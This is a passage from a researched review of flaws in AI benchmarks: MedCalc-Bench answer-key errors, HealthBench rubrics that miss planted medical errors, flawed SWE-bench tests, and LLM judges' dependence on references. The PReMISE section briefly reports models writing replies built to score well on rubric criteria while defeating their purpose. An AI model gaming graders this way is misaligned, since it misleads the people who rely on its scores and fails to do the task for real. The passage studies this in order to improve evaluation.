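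The second phase produced new answers for 887 items. Of these, 220 differed from the original by more than 5%, and in another 66 the runs agreed that the score couldn't be calculated. These 286 items make up 27.3% of the test set. Ye and colleagues call this a minimum, since the runs didn't agree on the other 160 items, which may be harder and contain more errors.

On the 50 disputed items, the physicians agreed with the new answers 74% of the time (95% confidence interval 60% to 84%) and with the originals 20% of the time (11% to 33%), so the new answers are clearly better on these items. But the researchers chose these items because the two answers differed widely, so neither percentage describes the benchmark as a whole.

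The physicians' results also suggest that the true error rate could be below 27.3%. If the original labels are right on 20% of all 286 flagged items, about 229 are wrong, or 22% of the test set. If the 160 unresolved items are all wrong too, the figure rises to 37%. Another group had earlier recommended removing 10.3% of the test items after a review by clinicians.

Some questions have more than one defensible answer, so it matters that only one physician reviewed each item. Notes may cover several months when the question doesn't say which date to use. Formulas also change. For a patient taking 70 mg of methadone a day, an older US guideline gives an equivalent morphine dose of 840 mg (70 × 12), and the current one gives 329 mg (70 × 4.7). A second physician might have agreed with the original answer on some items like these.

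Nearly all the new answers come from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Voting across five runs removes random slips, but if the model consistently misapplies a scoring rule, all five runs will probably contain the same error. The first phase used the same model, so the similarity between 26.6% and 27.3% is only weak confirmation.

### Why is the gap smaller than the ceiling formula predicts?

Ye and colleagues scored four leading models from early 2026 on the 887 items with new answers. The models scored 62.5%, 65.7%, 67.8% and 69.4% against the original key, and 16 to 23 percentage points higher against the new one.

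The simple formula predicts a larger gap. If all 286 flagged references are wrong, the error rate on these 887 items is 32.2% and the ceiling is 67.8%. If wrong answers also never match wrong references (m = 0), a model's true accuracy is its score divided by the ceiling. This gives the four models accuracies of 92%, 97%, 100% and 102%, which are 30 to 33 points above their scores. The 102% is impossible, and raising m doesn't fix it, because a model whose errors are independent of the key's errors still has an expected score of at most 67.8%.

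Nearly all of the real gap must come from the 286 flagged items, since the two keys barely differ on the rest. A gap of 16 to 23 points over 887 items is a net gain of about 142 to 204 correct answers. So on the flagged items, the models matched the new key 50 to 71 percentage points more often than the old one. To produce the predicted gaps, this difference would have to exceed 90 points.

The physicians' answers show why it is smaller. If the 50 items they checked are typical of all 286, someone who always agreed with the physicians would match the new reference on 74% of flagged items and the old one on 20%, a difference of 54 points. Switching to the new reference would therefore raise that person's score by about 17 points (0.54 × 32.2), which is within the range for the four models. The formula overestimates the change mainly because it treats every flagged original as wrong and every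 replacement as right.

Some models gained more than 17 points. The 50 items may be harder than the other flagged ones, or these models may share some of Gemini's mistakes, the problem Kim and colleagues found with model-written keys. The gap of 16 to 23 points is therefore between scores on two imperfect keys, and the models' true accuracy could differ somewhat from their scores on the new key.

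### Training on the old and new answers

As part of the audit, Ye and colleagues also tested how a faulty answer key affects a model trained on it. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a question several times and training makes the attempts that earn higher rewards more likely. They trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the same 4,593 items and changed only the answers used for rewards. One copy earned rewards for matching the original answers, and the other for matching new answers from the second phase.

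On the 50 items with physicians' answers, both copies started at 28%. The one trained on the original answers ended at 38.4% and the other at 51.9%, a difference of 13.5 points. The paper's 95% confidence interval of 10.6 to 16.6 points seems to reflect variation between stages of training, and it looks too narrow to include the uncertainty from having only 50 items.

These items also exaggerate the overall effect, because they are the ones on which the two keys differ most. On all 887 items, the gap was 8.7 points (71.4% against 62.6%). But that comparison scores both copies against Gemini's answers, and one copy had trained on answers from the same source, so it might have learned some of Gemini's habits as well as better medicine.

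On three other medical tests, including two later versions of MedCalc-Bench, the copy trained on the new answers scored about one point higher on average. So the faulty answer key lowered scores mostly on questions like those in training. Training on the new answers gave higher scores across nine combinations of training settings, but the researchers tested only one small model.

### Errors in the calculators

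In a separate audit, *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, Krohn-Grimberghe (2026) compared the scripts for all 55 calculators with the original medical sources and fixed over 20 errors, including wrong formulas, misplaced scoring thresholds and rounding mistakes. The script for an index of patients' other illnesses contained "liver_diease" instead of "liver_disease", so no patient with liver disease received the points for it, even when GPT-4 had extracted the diagnosis correctly.

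Ye and colleagues audited the original benchmark, v1.0, while Krohn-Grimberghe audited MedCalc-Bench Verified, a later revision with 1,100 test items. The benchmark's builders had begun publishing corrections in November 2025, and Ye and colleagues estimate that about 70% of the test items and annotations in v1.2 are replacements. The 27% error rate therefore doesn't apply to the newer versions.

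Differences between benchmark versions can look like differences in model ability. When Ye and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, it scored 62.6% on v1.0 and 80.5% on v1.2. Many items changed between the versions, so the gap reflects both better reference answers and different questions. In January 2026, Anthropic had published a score of 54.4% for the same model without naming the version. Ye and colleagues concluded that Anthropic had probably used v1.0.

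Krohn-Grimberghe also estimated the highest score a model could reach on the Verified version. GLM-4.6V, a mid-range model, answered 51.9% of the questions correctly with the standard prompt and 81.5% when the prompt included the calculator's formula and rules. Adding guidance on working through each step raised this to 82.0%, or 902 questions. GPT-5.2, a stronger model, then tried the remaining 198 and got 140 right.

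That left 58 items. Krohn-Grimberghe attributed 19 to errors in the references or scoring and 29 to the model, and couldn't decide about the other 10. Adding the two models' correct answers gives 1,042 out of 1,100, or 94.7%. Counting the 19 faulty and 10 ambiguous items as correct too gives 97.4%.

The paper rounds these figures to 95% to 97%, but they aren't the highest score a model could get against the released key. The audit used corrected calculators where it could, and it assumed that GPT-5.2 would also get the first 902 items right. The upper figure still counts 29 likely model errors as wrong, so a better model could exceed it. The sorting of the last 58 items also relied partly on GPT-5.2's assessment of its own answers, and no physician checked the sorting.

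The method could also miss errors because it examined only the items on which both models disagreed with the key. The formulas in the prompts came from the benchmark's own code. If a formula was wrong and the audit hadn't corrected it in the key, a model that followed it would match the wrong reference and be marked correct. This could explain some of the improvement from 51.9% to 81.5%. Even so, GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.6V together matched almost 95% of the references, which would be unlikely if GPT-4's extraction errors were still as common as in v1.0.

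## What does a rubric or test suite leave out?

Unlike MedCalc-Bench questions, most health questions that people ask a chatbot don't have a single number as the answer, so benchmarks often score the replies with rubrics. HealthBench, a prominent example that OpenAI released in 2025, has 5,000 health conversations, and physicians wrote the criteria for judging a model's reply to each one. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the average at 11.45 criteria per conversation. A physician could think of many more things that a good reply should do or avoid, so a rubric covers only part of an expert's judgement.

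### How a rubric becomes a score

Each HealthBench criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for things a reply shouldn't do. A judge decides whether the reply meets each criterion, without partial credit. The score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, divided by the total positive points available. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, write this type of score as

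score = Σ wₖvₖ / Σ max(wₖ, 0)

where wₖ is the number of points for criterion k, and vₖ is 1 if the reply meets it and 0 if not.

Suppose someone asks what to take for a mild headache, and a physician writes this (invented) rubric:

| Criterion | Points | Does the reply meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends a suitable over-the-counter painkiller | +8 | Yes |
| Lists symptoms that need urgent care | +7 | Yes |
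| Asks which other medicines the person takes | +5 | No |
| Recommends antibiotics | −6 | No |

The reply scores 15 out of 20, or 0.75. If it also recommended antibiotics, it would score 9 out of 20, or 0.45.

Now suppose the reply doesn't ask about other medicines but lists all the ones that are unsafe to combine with the painkiller. That might protect the person just as well, but it earns none of the 5 points, which is a false penalty. If the reply also recommends ten times the safe dose, it gets false credit, because no criterion mentions the dose and the score is still 0.75.

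Rubrics still have advantages over asking a judge for one overall mark. Anyone can see why a reply lost points and dispute the reason. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* that explicit criteria, each checked independently, make scoring easier to reproduce. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) write in *Autorubric* that marking each criterion separately also reduces the risk that a judge's general impression will influence every mark.

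Rubrics also scale. Tkachenko and colleagues note that a set of expert rubrics can require hundreds of physicians or bankers, but once the rubrics exist, a model can apply them to any number of replies. Judges can also apply them consistently. In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) found that different judges agreed closely on whether replies met the criteria in HealthBench Professional, a newer benchmark of clinicians' chats, with a kappa of 0.74 to 0.88 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

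### Criteria taken from a source

A rubric criterion can come from the task or from a document that already answers it. If a user asks for a comparison of three treatments, "compares all three treatments" is a fair requirement for any reply. A criterion taken from a document checks whether the reply includes something in that document, so a rubric built from such criteria leaves out whatever the document leaves out.

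*ResearcherBench* (2025) tests AI systems that search for information and write research reports. Its 65 questions about AI research come from settings such as laboratory discussions and interviews. According to *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet extracted key insights for the ResearcherBench rubrics from discussion records, research literature and expert opinions. Experts validated the insights, and master's and PhD students in AI then turned them into weighted criteria.

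Claude's list of insights is the intermediate representation here. Like the reviewers of the machine-drafted meeting lists, the experts could reject a wrong item fairly easily but had to think of a missing one themselves. Suppose a question asks why a training method is unstable, and the laboratory discussion offered two explanations. A report that gives a third, equally good explanation gets no credit for it unless someone thought to add it to the rubric. Two AI researchers work on each rubric and test it before use, so they have some chance of catching such omissions.

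The finished rubrics contain 931 criteria, about 14 per question, with weights from 1 to 3. A report's coverage score is the total weight of the criteria it meets, divided by the total weight of all criteria. The score is a form of recall, and false claims don't lower it because no criterion has a negative weight.

*Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes ResearchQA, which has about 21,400 questions and takes some of its criteria from survey and review papers. A survey usually covers more views than one laboratory's discussion, but it can't include findings published after it. A single reference answer covers even less. Farrow and colleagues list LiveMedBench, another medical benchmark, among those with criteria that a model generated from reference answers. Such criteria may reward a reply for resembling the reference as well as for being good.

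Judges also apply the ResearcherBench criteria less consistently than those in HealthBench Professional. Rao and Callison-Burch had two judges score reports from three AI systems, and the kappa between the judges was only 0.53. Both judges put Google's system ahead of OpenAI's. Google's lead was statistically significant with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge (0.692 against 0.620) but not with Gemini 3 Flash (0.810 against 0.771). The judges disagreed on 28% of the criteria about critical analysis, about twice the rate for criteria about listing items or going into depth.

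### When a good reply takes another route

A rubric can allow for several good answers if its author thinks of them. Some criteria in HealthBench Professional require "at least one of the following" and others require "all of the following". Neither type gives partial credit, so a reply that includes three of four required items gets no points, while one that includes a single item from an "at least one" list gets full points.

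Dixit and Hosseini measured how much these bundled criteria affect scores. They split each one into separate criteria with equal shares of its points, then had the same judge regrade the same replies. Scores rose by 18.9 percentage points on conversations with an "all of the following" criterion, because replies now earned partial credit, and fell by 8 to 16 points on those with an "at least one of the following" criterion. The opposite directions are good evidence that the structure of the criteria caused the changes, since a judge that had become stricter would have lowered both.

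Dixit and Hosseini recommend splitting bundled criteria, but this could make scoring less fair when a criterion requires "at least one" of several items. If two drugs are equally suitable, a reply that recommends one of them is fully correct, but it would get only half the points after a split. They acknowledge that the physician may have intended the original wording, and they leave it to clinicians to decide which scoring is better.

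When the researchers split all the bundled criteria, the overall scores of six models fell by 0.6 to 2.9 points, depending on the model and the judge, but the models' ranking stayed the same.

### When no criterion mentions the error

Farrow and colleagues tested the opposite problem in September 2026 by planting medical errors in replies. OpenAI's o3 model first wrote replies to questions from HealthBench (a sample of 500), HealthBench Professional and LiveMedBench. The researchers listed 13 types of error, such as wrong doses, missed drug interactions and invented studies. Once two models agreed that a type of error could apply to a reply, another model inserted one error of that type and left the rest unchanged.

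A program checked that the edit made only the declared changes. A judge checked that the error was present and could plausibly affect diagnosis or treatment. The researchers then scored the original and the altered reply with the benchmark's own rubric and grading method. The model that inserted the error was not told what the rubric contained.

Ties were the most common result on all three benchmarks. In one example, a hundredfold overdose made no meaningful difference to the score. To measure how well the scores separated the two versions, the researchers counted 1 when the original reply scored higher, 0.5 for a tie and 0 when the altered reply scored higher, so random scoring would average 0.5. HealthBench averaged 0.599, meaning the original scored higher only about 20 percentage points more often than it scored lower. HealthBench Professional was close to 0.5, probably in part because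 it has only about two criteria per conversation.

The original won most of the HealthBench comparisons for only 3 of the 13 types of error. Rubrics often covered predictable mistakes, such as failing to send someone to a doctor. They were much worse at catching wrong doses and numerical thresholds, because a physician can't list every wrong number in advance.

The ties matter because most of the planted errors weren't trivial. Twelve clinical reviewers, including doctors, medical students and physiotherapists, examined 117 of the HealthBench pairs, two reviewers per pair. In 80% of the reviews, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. The two reviewers disagreed on 31% of the pairs, mostly about error types such as overconfidence and fabricated evidence, which may mislead a patient without changing the treatment. They agreed that wrong doses and thresholds matter,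 but these were among the errors the rubrics were worst at detecting.

A second experiment supports the view that the problem is missing facts. Farrow and colleagues took 490 pairs of correct and false medical answers from an existing dataset and scored them with very specific rubrics written by a model with access to the relevant medical knowledge. On the hardest false answers, the rubrics averaged 0.792. When the researchers removed the criteria that check specific facts, the average fell to 0.662 and the share of ties rose from 3.6% to 39%.

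These results don't show how much HealthBench overstates the quality of real models, because that also depends on how often models make such errors on their own. No one verified that the original replies were free of errors, but comparing two nearly identical replies still isolates the effect of the planted error.

Adding a criterion for each type of error helped, but only with errors someone had thought of. On a HealthBench sample, these criteria caught 91% of fabricated evidence and 62% of treatment errors. But the judge often flagged real studies as fabricated, especially ones published after its training data ended. A checker that searched for outside evidence found many of the errors the rubrics missed, but it also flagged claims in 55% of the original replies.

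Broad criteria don't solve the problem either, because the judge then has to supply the missing facts. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shop that accepts returns of electronics within 30 days. A judge told to look for a "helpful, factual, and clear" reply may give a high score to one that invents a 60-day limit.

Roy and colleagues also had a model write replies meant to score well on a criterion while violating its purpose. These replies succeeded 46.4% of the time. Rewriting the criteria cut this to 36.0%, while agreement between judges hardly changed (0.531 before and 0.519 after, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement between judges is therefore weak evidence that replies scoring well on a rubric also meet its purpose.

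### Do physicians agree on whether a reply meets a criterion?

When a physician writes a criterion, the wording also leaves out some of what they had in mind, so another physician may apply it differently. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 decisions by 186 physicians on whether a reply met a criterion. Physicians who judged the same reply against the same criterion disagreed in 22.5% of cases. The data cover 34 general criteria that HealthBench uses for many conversations, so the results may not apply to criteria written for one conversation.

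The researchers then split the variation in the "met" and "not met" decisions by source. The criterion being judged explained 15.8% of it, because replies meet some criteria more often than others. The physician judging explained only 2.4%, so differences in physicians' strictness play a small part. The other 81.8% remained unexplained.

This last figure includes real differences between replies, as when both physicians agree that one reply meets a criterion and another doesn't, so it isn't the share of disagreement that remains unexplained. A rough calculation can separate the two. If physicians disagree on about 22% of cases, the average variance between their decisions on the same case is half of that, 0.11. The total variance is 0.18, so disagreement makes up about 61% of it. Subtracting the 2.4 points due to general differences between physicians leaves about 59 of the 81.8 points for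 disagreement about the same reply. The remaining 23 or so come from differences between replies.

Borgohain and Mariathas also found that the choice of criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases when the conversation was ambiguous or lacked important information, compared with 13.2% when nothing was uncertain. Genuine medical uncertainty made almost no difference (13.4%). But these categories of uncertainty together explained only about 3% of the variation, so clearer and more complete conversations would probably remove only a small part of the disagreement.

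The data can't show much about the rest, because 94.1% of cases were judged by exactly two physicians. When the two disagree, nobody can tell whether most physicians would side with one of them or split evenly. No physician judged the same case twice, so some of the disagreement could be lasting differences of opinion, and some could be decisions that the same physician would reverse on another day.

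The paper describes this disagreement as a ceiling on performance, but here too, the ceiling is higher than the rate at which annotators agree. Two physicians agree on about 78% of cases, and a judge could match about 89% of their individual decisions.

### Tests taken from one code change

Software benchmarks often use tests the way HealthBench uses criteria. In SWE-bench, a model receives a project's code and a description of a problem from GitHub, a site where developers share code. It has to write a fix that passes hidden tests. Some of these tests come from the code change that the project's developers accepted as the solution, so those tests may check how the developers solved the problem as well as whether it is gone.

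In 2024, OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of the problems to remove unfair ones, and 500 remained in a version called SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026, it explained in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* why it had stopped reporting scores on it. It had audited 138 problems that its o3 model didn't consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% of the problems turned out to have serious flaws in the tests or the description:

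- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and required details of one particular solution.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for features that the description didn't mention.
- The other 5.1% had various other flaws.

One problem asks the model to change a tool that draws diagrams of code so that it uses the code's type information. The developers' solution adds a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by name. The description never mentions this name, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another problem, the accepted change fixed three faults in a mathematical function, but the description covers only one. Models often fixed that one correctly and failed the tests for the other two. In both problems, as with the Ferrari in LoCoMo, the scoring relies on information that the model doesn't receive.

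The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems. OpenAI chose them because o3 struggled with them, and a flawed test is one reason a model might struggle. The audit found about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of all 500. This is a minimum, because the other 362 weren't audited. Overly lenient tests would be more likely to be among those 362, since they make a problem easier to pass.

OpenAI's other reason for dropping the benchmark was that models' training data included some of the problems and solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning included information about this parameter from the project's release notes.

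OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents with a human reviewer then judged 200 tasks (27.4%) broken, and software engineers judged 249 (34.1%) broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken. OpenAI says developers write tests to check a specific change, so the tests can reject other correct solutions.

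Some of the broken tasks can be passed, as the best models' pass rate of 80.3% shows, and some are too easy. The engineers found that the tests for 9.4% of the tasks check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. The agents put this figure at 4.1%. Both figures could be too low, since neither group reviewed the tasks that the filter had cleared.

### How common are faulty rubrics?

Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, propose a list of nine ways a rubric can fail, which they call RIFT:

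| Type of failure | What is wrong |
|---|---|
| Subjective language | A criterion uses a term such as "clear" without defining it |
| Ungrounded verification | A criterion requires a fact check but gives no facts or sources to check against |
| Non-atomicity | A criterion bundles several requirements together |
| Missing criteria | The rubric omits something that the task requires |
| Misalignment | A criterion rewards something other than what the task asks for |
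| Rigidity | A criterion is stricter or narrower than the task requires |
| Redundancy | Several criteria reward or penalise the same thing |
| Hackability | A reply can score highly without being better |
| Miscalibrated weighting | Less important criteria carry more points |

The wrong dose earned credit because the rubric lacked the criteria to catch it, and the correct fix was penalized because the tests required a particular function name. A rubric can also contain all the right criteria but give them the wrong weights. Aich and colleagues examined 60 expert-written rubrics for office and computing tasks. In 10 of the 48 rubrics where they could compare the weights with the importance of the criteria, less essential criteria tended to carry more weight. But the "expert panel" that judged importance was five personas played by GPT-5.5, so human experts might agree with the original weights.

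Dixit and Hosseini used an earlier version of RIFT, with eight types, to check HealthBench Professional. GPT-5.4 found a missing criterion in 97.7% of the conversations and marked 65.4% of the criteria as misaligned or rigid. A majority vote of five models gave 89.1% and 55.9%. These rates are hard to trust because the models hardly agreed on which criteria were faulty (kappa 0.08 to 0.30) and no clinician checked their decisions.

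Models may also report too many faults. Aich and colleagues deliberately damaged rubrics and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name the fault, if any. It recognised only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound. Some of the rest may have had real faults, since experts make mistakes too, but a model that finds fault with four in five undamaged rubrics isn't a reliable guide to how common faults are.

Reviewers found far fewer problems in another benchmark, *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which has 300 tasks for AI agents, such as sorting email or answering questions about a video. Two PhD students in computer science reviewed the rubrics for 180 of the tasks and judged that 94.4% measured the intended ability, 96.1% covered the main requirements and 97.2% relied on evidence available to the grader. The problems they found were mostly unclear rules for partial credit and criteria with a vague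 scope.

The benchmark's own team ran this audit, so it had an interest in a good result. But there are reasons to expect the benchmark's rubrics to be better than SWE-bench's tests. The team wrote 250 of the 300 tasks and their scoring plans from scratch. A second author reviewed each task, and the team tested it on several models before including it. Developers wrote SWE-bench's tests to check their own code and had no reason to allow for other solutions.

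The auditors in *Claw-Eval* also asked a less demanding question than Farrow and colleagues did. They checked whether each rubric covered the main requirements, not whether it would catch an unexpected error. A rubric for the headache question could pass that check and still allow full marks for a reply that gives a dangerous dose.

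## Does a judge need the raw input as well as the reference?

The judges for early image benchmarks often couldn't take images. LLaVA-Bench, a 2023 test of chatbots that answer questions about pictures, used GPT-4 as its judge and gave it captions and lists of object positions in place of COCO photographs. If a chatbot mentions a notebook that the captions and lists omit, such a judge can't tell whether the notebook is in the photograph or the chatbot invented it.

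Many judges can now read images, but some evaluations still give them captions. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) studies models that answer questions about images they never received. The researchers pair each question with the right image, a blank one or a wrong one, and give the judge, GPT-5.5, a caption of whatever the model was shown. A caption suits this task because the judge mostly needs to know what the image is about. If a model receives a photograph of a street and describes a patient's lungs, a one-line caption is enough for the judge to catch the error.

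The researchers checked their judge against 420 human labels. A wrong image of the same kind as the right one, such as another patient's chest X-ray, is harder to judge than a blank one. Two annotators disagreed on 46 of 140 such cases, compared with 13 of 140 cases with blank images. Most benchmark questions are about details, so their judges are more likely to need information that a caption leaves out.

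### What does a reference add to the source?

Kumar and colleagues (October 2026) found that their judges did much better with the source text than without it. They also tested the effect of a reference answer, using 632 sentences from news summaries that human annotators had already labelled as accurate or not. Gemini 2.5 Flash looked for errors in the summaries, with or without the original article and with or without a correct summary written by a person.

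| What the judge had besides the summary | Correct sentences flagged | Precision | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 54.4% | 0.565 |
| Reference summary | 85% | 53.5% | 0.552 |
| Article | 31% | 73.9% | 0.769 |
| Article and reference summary | 70% | 57.9% | 0.618 |

Precision is the share of the judge's complaints that point to a real error. Without the article, the judge's precision was barely above the roughly 51% it would get by flagging every sentence. The reference summary alone didn't help, and the small drop in balanced accuracy is within the margin of error. Giving the judge the article raised precision by 19.5 points, but giving it the reference summary as well reduced that gain by 16 points.

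With both texts, the judge flagged 93% of the wrong sentences, compared with 84% when it had only the article. It did worse overall because it raised more false alarms. Kumar and colleagues point out that a reference summary is only one of many acceptable summaries, so the judge may have flagged true details because the reference omits them, even though the article confirmed them. Kumar and colleagues also suggest that comparing two short texts is easier than searching an article, but they didn't test this explanation.

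Three runs of the reference conditions gave nearly identical results, but they all used the same dataset and judge. The judge also ran three times on each summary, and any complaint that appeared in at least one run was counted, which inflates the number of false alarms in every condition.

A reference was much more useful for questions with a single correct answer. On 500 pairs of correct and false answers, the judge's balanced accuracy was 0.645 with neither a reference nor the source knowledge, 0.852 with the source knowledge and 0.919 with the reference answer alone. Part of that advantage exists because a correct answer repeats the reference, which makes it easy to accept. The share of false answers caught is a fairer comparison, and it differed less. The judge caught 88% with the reference and 85% with the source knowledge.

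Kumar and colleagues conclude that a reference helps a judge when it gives the only acceptable answer and harms the judge when it gives one of many. This fits their results, but both experiments used correct references, so the conclusion doesn't cover wrong ones, such as "birds" for the picture of kites.

The conclusion also has better support than the theory behind it. Kumar and colleagues based their predictions on cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves, and recorded 83 of them before running the relevant experiments. Of the 81 they tested, 50 went in the predicted direction, but only 32 met the numerical threshold set in advance. The two predictions about reference summaries held, although the researchers had already seen some of the related results when they recorded them. They recorded no prediction for the single-answer experiment, which was exploratory.

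### Does the judge need the whole source?

Having a judge read a whole novel for every answer would be expensive, so it matters how much of the source the judge needs. In another experiment, Kumar and colleagues gave the judge only the three source sentences closest to each claim, which made up 11% of the source. The judge found 91% of the marked errors, compared with 93% when it had the whole source. False alarms rose from 3.4 to 3.7 per error-free answer.

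The selected passage has to be the right one, though. When the researchers gave the judge the source for a different question, it raised 20.9 false alarms per error-free answer, compared with 12.4 when it had no source. The sources in these tests were also short. On summaries of long documents, giving the judge the complete source raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700. A judge may therefore need someone to pick out the relevant passages of a long text, and for an answer about a character's motives, those may be scenes hundreds of pages apart.

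The missing source does more harm when a model uses the judge's feedback to revise its response. Kumar and colleagues gave models instructions with requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit, and then had them revise their responses. The original responses met 84% of the requirements. This fell to 70% after feedback from a judge that hadn't seen the instructions, but rose to 87% when models were told only to "revise". Feedback from judges that had the instructions raised it to 88%, hardly better than revising without feedback.

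### Why did references help in another study?

*References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion about open-ended answers. The researchers tested 11 open models as judges on five datasets, using references written by a stronger model, GPT-4o. Each judge read an instruction and two responses and picked the better one, and its accuracy was how often it agreed with human annotators.

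| Prompt | Accuracy without a reference | Accuracy with a reference |
|---|---|---|
| From LLMBar, an earlier study | 72.3% | 74.0% |
| From HREF, another earlier study | 72.5% | 74.8% |
| By Shi and colleagues | 73.7% | 79.1% |

The earlier prompts included a reference but gave little guidance on how to use it, and accuracy rose by only about two points. The new prompt adds instructions to check facts against the reference and consider how closely each response matches it. The judges in the news experiment may have lacked such guidance, since Kumar and colleagues changed only the block containing the source material between conditions. Better instructions might have reduced the judges' false alarms.

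But the new prompt also includes an instruction to discourage content that goes beyond the reference, which is the rule that penalises true extra details. The rule does less harm when a judge picks between two responses, because both usually contain some extra material and only the difference between them matters. A detailed response could still lose to a terse one solely because of its extra details.

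The tasks also differ in whether the judge needs information it doesn't have. A judge looking for errors in a news summary can't know what the article reported unless someone supplies that information. But a judge with enough knowledge could evaluate responses to many of the instructions that Shi and colleagues used without a reference. Their results fit this explanation, because weaker judges gained most from references. With the researchers' own prompts, a reference raised Mistral 7B's accuracy from 61.2% to 69.6%, but Llama 3.1 70B's only from 85.6% to 85.9%. When GPT-4o used its own references, its accuracy barely changed (87.6% against 86.8%), and on the summarisation dataset it didn't improve at all. However, Shi and colleagues report consistent gains for leading models on one dataset when people had edited the references.

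The two studies are therefore compatible. A reference from a stronger model can supply knowledge that a weak judge lacks and help it choose between two responses, but the reference can't show that a detail it omits is also missing from the source.

### What if the judge disagrees with the reference?

A judge doesn't always follow the reference it is given. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct reference answers with false ones in four sets of factual questions. Some replacements were random, such as a person with no connection to football for a question about goalkeepers, and others were plausible, such as a different goalkeeper. They instructed 13 judges to mark answers against whatever reference they received, so an answer that matched a false reference should have passed.

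The drops in accuracy were largest for most judges on SciQ, a set of science questions:

| Judge | Drop with random replacements | Drop with plausible replacements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.7 points | 22.0 points |
| Qwen3-30B | 49.3 points | 19.1 points |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 13.8 points | 3.5 points |
| GPT-5 | 2.3 points | 1.3 points |

With random replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to about 50%, which a judge could match by rejecting every answer. GPT-5 followed the references almost perfectly, and its accuracy fell by at most 3 points on each of the four sets. Real mistakes in answer keys are probably more like the plausible replacements, so the smaller drops are the better guide to the effect of real mistakes.

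Changing the prompt only partly helped GPT-4o. A more direct instruction reduced the drop for random replacements on SciQ from 48.7 to 34.1 points. Asking for step-by-step reasoning increased that drop to 66.2 points, although it slightly reduced the drop for plausible replacements.

Lee and colleagues found that accuracy fell most when the answer and the reference contained the same false claim. When a benchmark's key has errors, the judge's own knowledge therefore seems mainly to stop wrong answers from getting credit for matching the key, and it does less to help correct answers that the key contradicts. When a false reference matched the judge's own mistaken belief, the judge followed it about as reliably as a correct one. Two judges with different beliefs can also give the same model different scores on the same key.

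Leaving out the reference makes the judge depend even more on its own knowledge. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 judges decide, without references, whether other models' answers were correct. On average, each judge's acceptance rate was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share of answers that were correct. The LoCoMo judge was similarly lenient. The judges also scored much lower on questions they had answered wrongly themselves. However, Lin and colleagues attribute much of this difference to the answers being judged, because judges are better at accepting correct answers than rejecting wrong ones, and hard questions have fewer correct answers.

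The questions in both studies mostly test knowledge or reasoning, with no photograph or recording. A judge with the raw input could check a doubtful reference against it, which is better than relying on memory.

### Wrong answers and unexpected wording

A judge can fix some scoring errors without the raw input. *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (Ye, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photograph of a jet with the question "What airline is this?" The model answered "Air France", but the scoring program marked it wrong because the reference was "Airfrance". Anyone can spot this convention mismatch by comparing the two answers.

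The researchers collected 37,033 answers that the official scoring of six benchmarks had marked wrong. A language model, DeepSeek-Chat, read the question, the reference and the answer, but didn't see the image. It accepted 31.5% of the answers, and a second judge accepted 33.7%. In a human check of 570 items, people agreed with 97.6% of DeepSeek's acceptances, and DeepSeek had accepted 95.5% of the answers that people considered acceptable.

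The share varied a lot between benchmarks. These are the results for four open models:

| Benchmark | Share of errors judged acceptable | Average rise in score if counted as correct |
|---|---|---|
| ST-VQA (text in photographs) | 28–48% | 9.2 points |
| TextVQA (text in photographs) | 21–32% | 4.9 points |
| DocVQA (documents) | 19–46% | 2.4 points |
| InfographicVQA (infographics) | 7–9% | 2.5 points |
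| ChartQA, questions by people | 7–14% | 2.8 points |
| ChartQA, machine-generated questions | 0–4% | 0.2 points |

ST-VQA supplied about 70% of the errors, so the overall figure of 31.5% mostly reflects that benchmark. Lists and text copied from the image caused more trouble than numbers, which have fewer acceptable forms. Correcting the scores hardly changed the ranking of the four models. One pair of neighbours swapped places on TextVQA and another on DocVQA. But on each of the first three benchmarks in the table, the average correction was larger than the smallest gap between neighbouring models.

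A simple program could fix some of these cases. The researchers wrote rules that accept more forms of each reference and remove phrases such as "The drinks on ice are" from a model's answer. These rules recovered about 17% of the answers that the judge had accepted. Most of the rest involve paraphrases or alternative names, which are harder to handle with fixed rules.

The remaining 68.5% aren't all model errors, though. If an annotator misread a sign, a model that reads it correctly will disagree with the reference in substance, and a judge without the image will usually mark the model's answer wrong. The audit therefore separates unexpected wording from everything else, but it can't distinguish a model's mistakes from mistakes in the reference.

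### Do judges that see the image catch the errors?

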